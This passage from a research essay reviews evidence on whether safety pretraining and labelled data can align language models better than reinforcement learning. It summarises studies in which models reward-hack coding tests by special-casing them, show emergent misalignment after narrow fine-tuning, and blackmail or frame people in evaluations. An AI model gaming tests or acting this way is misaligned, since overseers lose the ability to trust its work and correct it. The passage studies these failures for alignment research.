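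Separate tests of the data changes support Dearnaley's case for including bad behaviour in the training set. Training only on the safest text raised the attack rate after maths fine-tuning from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding the rewritten text to the safest text lowered it to 33.6%, adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding the ethics articles lowered it to 20.0%. A model trained on harmful requests together with good responses seems to handle such requests better than one trained on few of them. Maini and colleagues got these gains from new examples, before adding any tags.

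Dearnaley concludes from the two papers that safety pretraining is the best known way to align a model. Both papers find that it beats fine-tuning alone, but neither properly compares it with reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left out the results because they were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues ran no such comparison. Their models were also far too small for the long agent tasks on which frontier models have tampered with tests.

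### Whether labelled data could replace reinforcement learning

The commenter who had asked Dearnaley whether reinforcement learning might be the only route to very capable systems pointed out that, if it were, avoiding it would mean not building such systems. The commenter added that it would then be misleading to call this a solution to inner alignment.

Dearnaley answered by proposing to turn whatever rater the reinforcement learning would have used into a pass-or-fail classifier and use it to label a large set of recorded episodes of the desired kind. A model would then be pretrained on the labelled episodes and generate conditioned on the good label. He claimed that this model would do the same job as the reinforcement learning model and behave more predictably. He thought the method could fail to replace reinforcement learning only if this claim were false or if nobody could obtain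 the episodes without reinforcement learning.

The commenter thought that inventive work was such a case. People want an AI that can think of a new kind of company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. No recordings of this exist, and founders can't write down every thought. Yet Jeff Bezos built Amazon, his first company, without training on a set of labelled examples. Dearnaley agreed that such a training set was impractical, but replied that reinforcement learning would need an accurate simulation of a company's staff, customers and competitors, which seemed equally impractical. He expected developers to build assistants for chief executives first and collect data from their use.

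The commenter also gave the example of chess in which rooks and bishops move at most four squares. A program could master it with few resources through reinforcement learning against itself, and the commenter could think of no other way. Someone else pointed out that a programmer could edit the rules in an older chess engine, which searches through moves and needs no training. The commenter accepted this but thought a variant of Go would have made the point. Dearnaley agreed that reinforcement learning makes some things easier but doubted that it is ever strictly necessary. He objected only to using it for alignment.

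How well this recipe works depends on where the episodes come from. If they come from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, they will contain that policy's reward hacks, which the labeller has to catch. If the developer samples episodes from the model itself, labels them, retrains and repeats, the labeller's errors grow with every round, as they did in the earlier best-of-16 example. Labelled data avoids this amplification when people have already produced plenty of good work to label. For abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, some process has to search for examples, and a scorer has to judge them.

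Good conduct raises a similar difficulty. Another commenter argued that teaching a model to act like a well-behaved human-level intelligence is different from teaching it to act like a well-behaved superintelligence, of which there are no examples. Dearnaley acknowledges that behaviour may become unpredictable in situations unlike the training data, but he calls this a problem for every machine learning model and observes that more capable models have generally coped better with unfamiliar situations. It is reasonable to hope that this will continue, but even a perfect labeller could not guarantee it, because it depends on how the model generalises.

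Dearnaley also thinks that good conduct doesn't need to be perfect. If an AI's moral judgement were reliable even 90% of the time, he would expect to build a more reliable system from several AIs that vote, debate and check one another. Such a system would be needed even at his own figure of 99%, because an agent that behaves well in 99% of its decisions has only a 37% chance of making 100 independent decisions without a bad one. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which voting can't correct.

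### Whether the training survives what comes after

Most developers will use reinforcement learning to make their models more capable, whatever they do about alignment. A well-behaved pretrained model is useful to them only if it still behaves well after that training.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is the largest controlled study of the pretraining stage among those discussed here. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and varied the material about AI in the data. One version left out most discussion of AI. Others added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and acted either well or badly. The researchers then tested each model on thousands of short scenarios, each with a choice between a good and a bad action. They had written synthetic documents to match one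 set of scenarios and held out the other set.

| Training data | Bad choices, matched scenarios | Bad choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

These results complicate premise 4. Changing 1% of the data changed behaviour by 36 percentage points, so the share of good examples in the whole training set poorly predicts how the model will act. The premise can still hold if the share is measured separately for each kind of situation. Most web text doesn't discuss what an AI should do when someone tries to shut it down, so the added documents probably made up much of what the model had read about such situations. A developer would therefore need to know the share of good examples for each kind of situation,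 including rare ones.

The effect lasted through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout (without that instruction, the fine-tuned models chose badly 15.2% and 13.2% of the time, respectively). This would make it much cheaper to find failures, edit the data and retrain, which is how Dearnaley expects developers to improve their training sets. The method lowered average scores on general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

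Choosing between two written options is very different from acting as an agent, and Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. They also report that their documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of misconduct makes a model misbehave broadly.

Other findings are mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews studies that add such documents between pretraining and later training. In one study, documents about a model's constitution (a written statement of the principles it should follow) improved the model's behaviour on agent tasks, and the effect could persist through reinforcement learning. In another, the effects tended to disappear when the model was trained to reason, and more realistic tests showed no clear improvement.

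Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether documents could protect a model against the side effects of learning to hack. Anthropic had found that permitting reward hacking in the training prompt stopped most of the wider misconduct. Jose and Stastny tried to put the same permission into the model beforehand:

1. They wrote about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix flaws. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these, mixed with ordinary text.
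2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, and gave it hints about how to cheat.
3. They tested it for other misconduct, such as blackmailing someone to block a new monitoring system or framing a colleague.

After the first step, the model spoke favourably of reward hacking and held to that view in debate. But the documents did not protect it. After reinforcement learning, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, while models without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. A permissive prompt during reinforcement learning did work, keeping scores close to those of models that had never learned to hack. (An outside replication by Golechha and colleagues, on other models, had found no measurable benefit from such prompts.)

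Documents did shape later training when Jose and Stastny used them to link reward hacking with particular ethical views. Models that learned to hack took on those views. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one, such as the association between cheating and bad character.

Dearnaley proposes teaching good conduct, not excusing cheating, so this experiment does not refute him. It does show that a developer can't judge whether such training worked by asking the model what it believes. The reinforcement learning in the third step of a real pipeline may still change the model in ways its answers did not predict.

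### Misconduct learned from examples

Supervised training can also cause misconduct that spreads beyond the training task. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on examples of insecure code whose flaws the answers did not disclose. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar spread after fine-tuning on demonstrations of reward hacking, even though the hacks were harmless. Neither study used a scorer in training, so the misconduct did not come from exploiting one.

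Premise 4 predicts behaviour only in situations like those in the examples, and most of this misconduct appeared elsewhere. But the finding is a reason to doubt that 1% bad examples would lead to only about 1% bad behaviour, since one kind of bad example can affect the model's behaviour in general. It is unclear how much harm 1% would do, because these experiments trained models on the misconduct itself, not on a small amount of it mixed into good data. Conditional training may help, since the model can learn from a "bad" label that people don't want the behaviour, much as a permissive prompt gives a hack an innocent explanation. But labels can't help with bad examples that the labeller mistook for good ones.

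Correct labels may not be enough either. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) used coding problems in which one of the tests shown to the model was wrong, so the model could pass that test only by writing a special case for it.

1. They told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if this required special cases. It did so in 28% of its answers.
2. They sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks. An AI judge did most of the checking, and a manual search found two or three hacks that it had missed. This left 146 examples.
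3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on those examples without the instruction to pass the tests at any cost.

The fine-tuned model hacked new problems of the same kind significantly more often than the original model did. When the instruction stayed in the training prompt, hacking fell, as one would expect from training on honest answers.

The answers included the model's reasoning, which the instruction had influenced. In half of the examples the model mentioned the tests, and in 32% it stated an intention to pass them. In some it considered a special case before choosing the honest solution. Training strengthened this reasoning, which sometimes led to a hack on new problems. Turner, who supervised the work, had suggested that perfect labels might still produce bad behaviour. He sees the result as support for his view that training reinforces the thinking behind an answer as well as the answer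 itself.

Part of the effect may occur only when a model learns from its own outputs. To check, the team fine-tuned other OpenAI models on the same examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had already hacked often. Every model still hacked more than it did when training kept the instruction in the prompt. The team did not try training on the answers without the reasoning, which would show more directly whether the reasoning was responsible.

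These examples could fairly be called badly curated, since a third of them described an aim that the developer did not want. But screening out such examples is harder than checking results. A labeller would have to reject even a correct function if the reasoning before it had looked for a way round the tests. The labeller would also need to know which prompt had produced the text, because the same answers reduced hacking with the instruction and increased it without it. Azarbal and colleagues say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models hack today. They are more concerned that any training which makes a model think more about hacking could also make it hack more, however well the developer detects hacks.
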